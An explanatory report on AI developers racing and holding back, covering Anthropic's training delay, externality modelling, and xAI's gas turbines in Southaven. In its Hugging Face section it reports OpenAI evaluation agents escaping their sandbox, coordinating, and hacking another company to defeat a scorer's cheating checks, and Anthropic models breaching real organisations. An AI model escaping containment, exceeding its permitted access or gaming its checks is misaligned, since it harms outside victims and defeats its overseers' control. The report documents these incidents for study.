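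OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company, but this practice slows research very little, and thezvi writes that neither company has given the evaluators the full access it promised. Google kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed its training run, and OpenAI's pauses followed incidents of its own, so neither company's conduct shows that developers copy restraint that requires a real sacrifice. Customers can also reward less restraint. Anthropic's biology safeguards are so strict that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against it, according to Amodei's list of sacrifices.

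### What outsiders can check

The critic in Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could confirm the delay. Nobody else saw the original date for the training run or will see it begin. The 14-day rule is also hard to confirm, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will check which projects used the new model.

Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. It listed this among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The critic thinks Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership. But he accepts that the company probably did delay the pretraining, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal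 consequences.

Anthropic might have lost little even from a real change of date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time refining them anyway. The timing makes this plausible, since Anthropic completed one of its unreleased models in September or October. Another reader replied that if the pause were only a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

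Some critics also point out that no law has ever forced these companies to race, and thezvi notes in a LessWrong post that they could choose to stop. Whether they should depends on what would happen next. A commenter on the post used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's decision to carry on. In the commenter's example, superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of coming first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67%. If Anthropic drops out, the chance falls to 60%.

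The argument assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make the race more dangerous. If the added competition lowered everyone's chance of success by more than seven percentage points, Anthropic would do better to leave. The comparison also covers only stopping for good. A short delay could be worthwhile even for a company that is right not to stop alone. Suppose a six-week delay reduces Anthropic's chance of coming first from 33% to 30%. On these numbers, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance that Anthropic's own system is safe from 80% to a little over 82%.

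### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. This could mean investors thought holding back would cost nothing, or even expected to profit from it.

But the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index must buy the shares of any company that joins it, which pushes up the price, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. Other investors often buy beforehand in anticipation of this demand. The shares had gained about 11% on the previous trading day and were up another 3% before the market opened on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

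Investors also had other reasons to buy. Several investment banks had just begun to recommend the shares, and bargain hunters were attracted by a recent drop below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold them. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) lists both reasons, along with the index and Amodei's safety proposals. The timing of the rise doesn't show which of these caused it. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and 11% by early afternoon, and rose further before the close. Index funds buying at the end of the day could produce that pattern, but so could investors taking a few hours to digest a long essay.

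A small cost would not have been visible either. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion before trading began that day, so a delay that cost it $10 billion would have lowered the share price by about 0.6%. Investors had also known of a delay for five weeks, and may have reacted to other parts of the essay, such as Amodei's call for rules that a company of Anthropic's size can afford more easily than a small competitor can. A rise for that reason would show that investors expected to gain from regulation, not that they thought holding back would cost Anthropic nothing.

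### Short delays and long ones

Nobody can know where Anthropic and OpenAI would have stood if they had held nothing back in 2026. The delays may have lost them customers or discoveries that nobody recorded. Still, both companies were among the leaders before the delays and remained so in late November, when both had new flagship models on sale. Leading companies could therefore hold back for a few weeks without losing their place among the leaders.

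These cases probably make restraint look less harmful to developers than it usually is, since a company is more likely to hold back when a delay would do it little damage. A developer that is already behind, or running short of money, might lose its investors if it delayed by the same six weeks. It would also have less reason to announce that it had considered a delay and decided against one.

Long delays remain untested. The longest of these delays, four months for Mythos, applied only to general release, and Anthropic kept developing new models throughout. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, a six-week halt to all its research would halve that lead, and a four-month halt would put it a month behind. None of these companies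 has stopped work for that long while its rivals carried on. If Amodei extends the current delay past January, Anthropic will begin to see the effects of a longer one.

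## Why harm to outsiders is left out, and the environmental case

When Anthropic delayed its models, the company and its investors bore most of the cost. Much of the harm from racing falls on people who have no part in the decision, such as families living beside a power plant that a developer built in a hurry. Economists call an effect on outsiders, good or bad, an externality. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses this idea to sort AI risks by "reach", meaning whether the consequences stay with the people involved or spill over to others. Security breaches and misinformation also harm outsiders, but pollution is easier to measure.

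Rivals may agree about safety and survival, and even care equally about one another, without giving any weight to outsiders. Ending the race may therefore not be enough to protect outsiders.

### Four developers and everyone else

In this purely illustrative model, four developers each choose a scale of activity, a, such as the amount of computing they run. Each unit gives its developer a benefit v, and each unit above the rivals' average gives a further gain r. Running a units costs a²/2 in total, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Each unit also does damage D. Each of the four developers bears a share k of that damage, and outsiders bear the rest.

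A developer acting alone expands until another unit would bring it no gain, at a = v + r − kD. If the four agree on a common scale, r drops out because they can't all be ahead of the average. Each also counts the damage it does to the other three, so they choose v − 4kD. The best scale for everyone, outsiders included, is v − D.

Suppose v is 6, r is 3, D is 4 and k is 0.1. The developers together then bear 40% of the damage and outsiders bear 60%.

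| | Activity per developer | Gain to each developer | Harm to outsiders, per developer | Overall result, per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.6 | 0.9 | 20.6 | −19.8 |
| No prize for being ahead, no agreement | 5.6 | 9.0 | 13.4 | −4.5 |
| Agreement among developers | 4.4 | 9.7 | 10.6 | −0.9 |
| Best for everyone | 2 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The race leaves each developer with a gain of only 0.9, so they have good reason to end it. An agreement raises that gain to 9.7 and roughly halves the harm to outsiders. But the developers have no reason to cut their activity below 4.4. Cutting it to 2 would reduce the harm to outsiders by 5.8 per developer, but it would also reduce each developer's gain by 2.9. At 4.4, developers and outsiders together are still slightly worse off than if the developers had done nothing.

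Developers with shared stakes would also choose 4.4, even without an agreement, because they would count each other's gains and losses but nobody else's. Ending the race removes the competition for position, but developers still ignore harm to outsiders. This neglect gets worse as k falls. If outsiders bore all the damage, the developers would agree on 6, three times the best level.

### Electricity in a hurry

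Data centres used about 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and could use 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030, according to Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*. The Electric Power Research Institute projects 9% to 17%. Even the low ends of these ranges would roughly double the share in six years.

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers build their own gas-fired plants. In the first half of 2026, the gas capacity in development to supply American data centres directly nearly doubled, to 189 gigawatts. Developers may never finish all of it. Nearly half of the proposed equipment is piston engines or simple turbines, which emit more per unit of electricity than combined-cycle plants, which also generate power from their exhaust heat.

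Many data centres also evaporate water to cool their machines, and all of them eventually discard chips and servers. A race may shorten the working life of this hardware, because a developer that keeps its old chips risks falling behind. Researchers know much less about these effects than about energy use. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects. Of these, 72% dealt with energy use or carbon dioxide, fewer than 5% with water, and very few with materials.

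### The turbines at Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok models at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The electricity comes from gas turbines about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. The company brought in portable turbines because the grid could not deliver enough power on its timeline, as reported by Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The first arrived in August 2025. By July 2026 there were 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes.

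Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no air permits. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. In March 2026 the state did issue a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines on the same site. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had this equipment in late July, according to Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*.

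Qiang and colleagues used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, which harms the lungs, around the turbines. They compared 2026 with the same days and hours in the two previous years, and with areas 10 to 20 kilometres away. Between April and July, the amount within five kilometres rose by about half. They found no increase as unusual at any of 656 urban locations across the country in any year since 2020.

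Several checks suggest that the turbines caused the increase. It grew as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind of the site. Two older power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. Construction at the site before the turbines arrived had no visible effect. About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, 76% are Black and 27% are below the federal poverty line.

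Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. These deaths come from fine particles that form from nitrogen oxides in the air. The estimate rises to 8.5 deaths a year when based on a more recent study of how such particles affect death rates. Neither figure includes childhood asthma, ozone or the particles the turbines emit directly.

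The size of the emissions is also in doubt. Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour from records of the turbine models and their running time. Gauld and colleagues used satellite images of the plume and estimated 870 kilograms an hour, about 19 times what they would expect from the permanent plant under its permit. That figure includes a correction factor of 1.78, because their method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants with known output. Without the correction, their estimate would still be more than twice the lower one. However, tests of similar turbines elsewhere and records of gas deliveries to the site fit the lower figure fairly well. If the higher figure is right and deaths rise in proportion, the turbines cause about 18 deaths a year instead of 4.4.

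### How the harm drops out of the calculation

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, partly because the company doesn't publish its hourly emissions. Official monitors don't help either, because the two nearest recently active ones for nitrogen dioxide are 25 and 28 kilometres away, outside the affected area, and the nearer one had reported no data for 2026 by May. Nobody can trace a particular death to a particular turbine, especially when about half of the estimated deaths occur more than 150 kilometres from the site. Harm from carbon dioxide is even harder to attribute to anyone, since the gas adds to warming worldwide over decades.

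State borders also matter because Mississippi gets most of the investment and construction work but only 18% of the estimated deaths. Tennessee has 35%, and other states have the rest. Over 30 years, catalytic controls on new turbines would prevent harm worth about 1.5 to 1.6 times their cost. If the benefits fall in the same places as the deaths, each dollar spent on controls would prevent less than 30 cents of harm in Mississippi. For a state that counted only harm to its own residents, the controls would be worth their cost only if it bore about two-thirds of the total harm. The company's share is smaller than Mississippi's, unless taxes or liability raise it.

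Calling a turbine "temporary" also understates its harm. Suppose a catalyst costs $10 million and prevents $500,000 of damage a year. Leaving aside interest and running costs, it prevents $15 million of damage over 30 years, which is more than it costs. Over a one-year stay, it prevents damage worth only 5% of its cost. But a turbine that leaves Southaven can keep polluting somewhere else. The company that leases these turbines to xAI spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts. If each regulator considers only the turbine's stay in its own area, none of them will find the catalyst worth buying.

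Secrecy can keep the public from learning even basic facts that the regulator knows. In *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that emails from the regulator showed 59 turbines without permits in the summer of 2026, about twice as many as the company had admitted. Whatever xAI's reasons were, a developer in a race has a motive for this kind of secrecy, because rivals can estimate its computing power from the size of its power plant. Satellites now make the worst cases hard to hide, but Gauld and colleagues could not have detected a plant whose emissions were only as high as they expected from the permit.

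A developer may also gain the time it wanted before anyone can stop it. At Colossus 1, an earlier data centre in Memphis, xAI began running as many as 35 turbines without permits in June 2024. It removed the unpermitted ones only after lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice of a lawsuit a year later, according to IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. That account comes largely from the lawyers' organisation.

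### National security as a reason

The NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines in April 2026, under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens sue to enforce the law. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power for AI that supports military operations, as quoted by Mississippi Free Press. The government had never joined a citizen suit against a private company to argue that the court must dismiss it, according to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*.

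In a sworn statement, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, warned that losing the data centre's power would weaken the military's ability to keep pace with adversaries, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. He called Grok one of only four frontier models able to support national security work across classified networks, and described its use in choosing targets during the war with Iran. This is the kind of defensive reasoning that drives the security dilemma, and here some of the harm falls on the people breathing the exhaust.

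The government is right that an immediate shutdown would be disruptive. Turbines without catalysts made up 1,540 of the 1,771 megawatts on site in August, or 87%. But turbines with catalysts emit about 90% less nitrogen oxide for the same electricity, so once xAI fitted catalysts or finished the permanent plant, the military could have its AI with less pollution. The conflict is over how much computing xAI would lose until then. The Justice Department's argument also has no obvious limit, because almost any rule that slows a military supplier could help an adversary catch up.

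Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request on 19 October, finding national security concerns irrelevant to the case, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. Four days later, the government asked the court to declare that the suit could not continue over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On 30 October, Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources. She had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop using them during the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

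Mississippi gave different reasons for the original exemption, namely the trailers and the short stays. Governor Tate Reeves defended the project mainly as the largest private investment in the state's history. The federal government used rivalry to defend the exemption after the fact, and there is no direct evidence that rivalry led Mississippi to grant it. States may also be racing each other, since a state that requires catalysts could lose a $20 billion project to a neighbour that doesn't.

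The same argument has been common in debates over AI rules. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any safeguard could. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law. OpenAI and Google also stressed international competition when they advised the government on AI policy that year. Companies that want fewer rules for commercial reasons can make this argument too, so it is hard for a regulator to tell whether the security need is real.

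### How much of the damage comes from racing

A company with no rivals would still hurry to open a data centre. Gaffney quotes Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, who says companies lose potential revenue every day they are offline. The research firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt site would earn roughly $30 million a day. Rivals add to the pressure because customers who go elsewhere may not come back. But nobody has measured how much of xAI's hurry came from rivalry and how much from ordinary demand.

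The emission rates limit how much of the pollution either kind of hurry can explain. Turbines without catalysts emit about 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. The power plants that would supply extra electricity to the regional grid emit 0.18, and turbines with catalysts emit 0.04. For the same amount of electricity, xAI would have produced about 60% less of this pollution by waiting for the grid, or about 90% less by waiting for catalysts. Racing can account for at most these shares of the pollution, and probably much less.

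Most of the carbon dioxide, by contrast, would probably be emitted even without the hurry, because catalysts don't remove it and the grid burns gas too. The amount depends mostly on how much electricity the data centre uses.

A truce among developers might not reduce that amount. When Anthropic postponed its next training run, it did not have to leave its chips idle, because it had struggled to serve its customers and could easily find other uses for them. The turbines at a site like Southaven would then run as before. A truce would save electricity only if it also slowed data centre construction or led developers to use fewer chips, for example by removing the need for several companies to train very similar models.

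At Cleanview's rates, Colossus 2 would earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so the estimated $49 million of damage is less than half a percent of revenue. Even if emissions are four times as high, the damage is no more than about 2% of revenue. In the model's terms, D is small compared with v. The air pollution at Southaven is therefore a strong reason to fit catalysts but only a weak reason to close the data centre. Revenue is a poor measure of public benefit, though, and the people near the site receive hardly any of it. The damage figure also leaves out carbon dioxide, noise and asthma.

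### Efficiency, clean power and useful AI

Defenders of the industry reply that chips are becoming more efficient, that companies buy clean power, and that AI can help the environment, for instance by balancing electricity grids. Much of the research supports them. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 82% of the environmental studies they reviewed presented AI's effects as positive and 8% as negative.

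Those percentages give every study equal weight, however, so a study of one small energy-saving tool counts as much as a study of a country's data centres. Among studies of particular uses of AI, 92% were positive, but researchers often choose to study tools designed to help the environment. Only 11% of the studies looked at wider effects, such as changes in how much people consume, and 53% of those were positive. The main literature search also ended in December 2024, before the Southaven turbines and most of the gas projects now in development.

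In the illustrative model, cleaner power that halves D from 4 to 2 cuts total damage by 49%. Racing developers expand only from 8.6 to 8.8, because they had mostly ignored the damage anyway. More efficient chips reduce damage less reliably because they also make computing cheaper. If they halve D but raise v from 6 to 8, developers expand to 10.8 and total damage falls by only 37%.

Growth can cancel the whole efficiency gain. If each task takes half as much electricity but customers run three times as many tasks, electricity use rises by 50%. A race makes this more likely, because a developer that saves money on computing expects its rivals to spend their own savings on larger models.

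Offsets also tend to benefit different people from those who are harmed. A company that pays for a new wind farm in another state may cancel out some of its carbon dioxide, which warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, but the wind farm does not improve the air in south Memphis.

On-site power plants have one benefit for other people nearby. Reeves says that by generating its own electricity, xAI spares residents the higher bills that a surge in demand would bring, according to Associated Press' *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026). In March, xAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed a pledge to protect customers from such increases. That benefit is spread among electricity customers across the region, while people close to the turbines get the exhaust and noise. Taylor Logsdon lives near the Southaven plant, and her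 children say the sound keeps them up at night. Her mortgage is about $500 a month, and she doesn't believe the family could afford to move.

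## Security and epistemic harms to outsiders

Unlike residents of Southaven, who know where the noise comes from, the victims of a runaway AI system may not know the source of the harm. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, it had already called in law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own models had carried out the attack.

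### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had been running a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, which helps it decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To see everything a model can do, OpenAI turns off the protections that normally block hacking and relies on a sealed environment to contain the model. The models work there as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

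About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI reported in its technical account that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

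Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar models for cheating, and that agents were more likely to join in when their tasks were hard. OpenAI says the agents went looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce answers that would pass, but expected the scorer to check for cheating and reject those answers. They attacked another company to get around this check, although as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built one.

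OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | An alarm went off in the research network | Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | An internal service crashed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the routes it knew about |
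| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July |

Researchers cited in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) said agents had also hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses in May. In its report, OpenAI describes agents using exposed account credentials that month but says there is no evidence of a link to the July breach.

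### Who paid for it

Hugging Face, which has about 200 employees, did much of the cleanup. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company describes rebuilding machines, replacing stolen credentials and hiring forensic specialists while its staff worked around the clock. It also advised users to replace their access credentials as a precaution. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf later said the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report.

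Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence work and to publish complete records of the agents' actions. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs described them in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Delangue told CNN that his company had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with a large AI developer, according to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). A victim that can't afford to sue has to rely on the developer's goodwill for compensation and records of what happened.

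The breach caused no obvious lasting harm to Hugging Face. In September, Nvidia announced a deal to buy it for $12.93 billion, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). A clinic or a small supplier with no security team might have fared much worse.

### Competition or ordinary error

OpenAI traces the breach to faulty tasks, bad lessons learned in training, unknown flaws in its software and weak controls. A company without rivals could have made the same mistakes, but it could also have put more into monitoring. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Delangue called constant monitoring of agents' logs "101", meaning basic practice, in Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026).

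The restart on 7 July, two days after staff had found agents in control of an internal service, looks like the most hurried decision. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. If so, they might have restarted just as quickly without any competitors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others, which is consistent with either hurry or a failure to understand the problem.

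A developer is more likely to make even an honest mistake when others will bear part of the damage. Suppose a two-week halt would cost a developer $20 million and prevent a 10% chance of a break-in that does $300 million of damage. The halt would prevent $30 million of expected damage, so it is worth the cost. But if the developer would bear only a quarter of the damage, the halt would save it an expected $7.5 million, and it would have no financial reason to stop. Having a rival makes the halt more expensive, because the developer may lose customers as well as time.

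Holding the model back from customers would not have helped Hugging Face, since OpenAI had no plans to release it. Longer testing might have given the agents more opportunities to escape. Whether a delay makes outsiders safer depends on what the developer does during it.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful program that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company.

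Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment. One of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real, but an older one carried on.

This looks even more like ordinary error than OpenAI's case does, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI and so had a reason to present it that way. Its post lists several ways in which its incidents were milder than OpenAI's. Competition probably matters more because it increases the number of tests. Only about one run in 23,500 caused a break-in, but a developer that keeps producing new models and testing each one thousands of times will eventually see even rare failures.

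Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. They might never have found out if OpenAI had not disclosed its own breach. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures do not establish a pattern across the industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, but these include faked results and other misbehaviour that harmed no outsiders.

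### Theft and spread

A stolen model can do more harm than an escaped agent, because the developer can't shut it down or keep its safeguards in place. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. They thought protection against the most capable states would take years and need help from governments.

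Racing makes this problem worse because the weights are worth more to a thief who is trying to catch up, and the developer has less time to protect them. The developer also has less interest in security than the public does. A theft reduces the developer's lead, but the thief may also use the model against hospitals and banks that the developer has never dealt with.

Capabilities also spread without theft, mainly through open models. OpenAI expects criminals and hostile states to refine groups of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and calls such attacks a credible near-term threat. Most of these attackers could never have trained a frontier model. If several companies reach a capability within months of each other, attackers have more models to steal or imitate. Outsiders such as town councils then have to defend themselves, even though they gain nothing from any company's lead.

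The same spread helped Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own machines and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. AI had also helped them detect the intrusion. When a reader of a Hugging Face post about the attack asked whether smaller organisations could do the same, another reader replied that four small machines would be enough.

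Outsiders also gained something from the escape. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited to JFrog, the software's maker, whose fixes can protect every organisation that uses the product. Defenders get a similar benefit when models find flaws before attackers do, but in this case the agents had already exploited them.

### Persuasive and synthetic content

Developers who release a persuasive system before anyone understands its effects can damage people's ability to form true beliefs and to know whom or what to trust. This epistemic harm is harder to detect than a break-in, which leaves traces that an investigator can follow.

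In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later admitted that it should have listened to the testers. The users' approval was part of the problem, since people may enjoy a system that misleads them.

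In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people in a study can easily say they changed their minds to please a researcher, but are less likely to give away money for that reason.

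In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. A developer that trained its model to be more persuasive could therefore make it less truthful without meaning to.

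Persuading a volunteer who has agreed to talk is much easier than reaching a voter who isn't interested. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that campaign contact has, on average, zero effect on which candidate people choose in general elections. Even tripling a very small effect would leave it small. AI could change this by holding long conversations with millions of people at little cost, but only if those people wanted to talk.

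Studies of the 2024 elections found less harm than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament campaigns, and found no clear sign that they changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made much of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. These findings are reassuring about 2024, but they don't cover the models that beat the debate champions, which came later.

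Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Outsiders could lose this benefit if developers held back every persuasive system. If synthetic content became common, outsiders could also lose trust in genuine evidence, because a politician caught on tape could more plausibly call the recording a fake.

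### Less disclosure

Outsiders can judge a system's effects only if they know something about it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Those two reasons are hard to separate, because publishing how a model finds software flaws might help attackers as well as competitors. Some secrecy therefore protects outsiders.

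Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed the companies and the questions between editions, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. The index can't show how much of the secrecy comes from rivalry, but IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. IBM may be able to disclose more because it isn't competing to build the most capable model.

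METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a clearer example of commercial limits. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase some of the rest. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. But METR also acknowledges that it considered how the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

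Competition can also encourage disclosure. OpenAI was praised for its candour, and Anthropic published its own incidents nine days later, when silence would have been risky. But companies have more reason to publish what makes them look responsible than what would help a rival or worry a customer, so outsiders may learn very little about the next model even if they learn a lot about a breach.

### Talk of a race

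Talk of a race can mislead people even if every published test score is correct. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argue that race rhetoric can do harm on its own, apart from the dangers of an actual race or of somebody winning it. People who believe that the winner will take everything have less patience for discussing safety, and they may see those who call for cooperation as disloyal. Governments that were not racing may start to. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would rather describe AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

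Their paper argues its case without measuring the effects of the rhetoric. The American missile build-up after Khrushchev's boasts fits the argument well, but today's rivalry between AI companies is real, and milder language would not end it. Race rhetoric is most misleading when it treats different contests as one. American and Chinese companies clearly compete to sell AI models, but Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence. A voter who hears only of "the AI race" cannot tell that the second claim is much weaker than the first.

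Poor information and talk of a race make restraint harder to agree on. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. The table shows how sure the developer should be after reading a public report that its rival is holding back, depending on what it believed before and how often such reports are right.

| Confidence before the report | After a report that is right 90% of the time | After a report that is right 70% of the time |
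|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 78% |
| 40% | 86% | 61% |

In both cases, the developer holds back if the reports are reliable. If they are unreliable, it races even when the rival has stopped. Before the developer reads any report, race talk lowers its confidence that the rival has stopped. That confidence would have to fall below about 31% before a report that is right 90% of the time was no longer enough for the developer to hold back.

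## What could make restraint the better choice

Accurate reports about a rival help a developer only if it wants to hold back when the rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that knows its rival has stopped still gains by racing, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty can reduce the gain from racing alone (T), and a good fallback can reduce the loss from holding back alone (S). Either change may do little for outsiders unless developers also bear more of the harm they cause.

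### Penalties for racing

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gained 3 points by racing whatever the other did, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 3 points for racing makes holding back the better choice. In the assurance game, a penalty of 6 points lowers how confident an actor must be that its rival will hold back from 80% to 40%. If inspectors catch only one offender in three, the penalty must be three times as large to have the same effect.

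A law can impose such penalties on every company in a country at once. In the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei sets out five principles for an American law that would cover only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it, and would report serious incidents.
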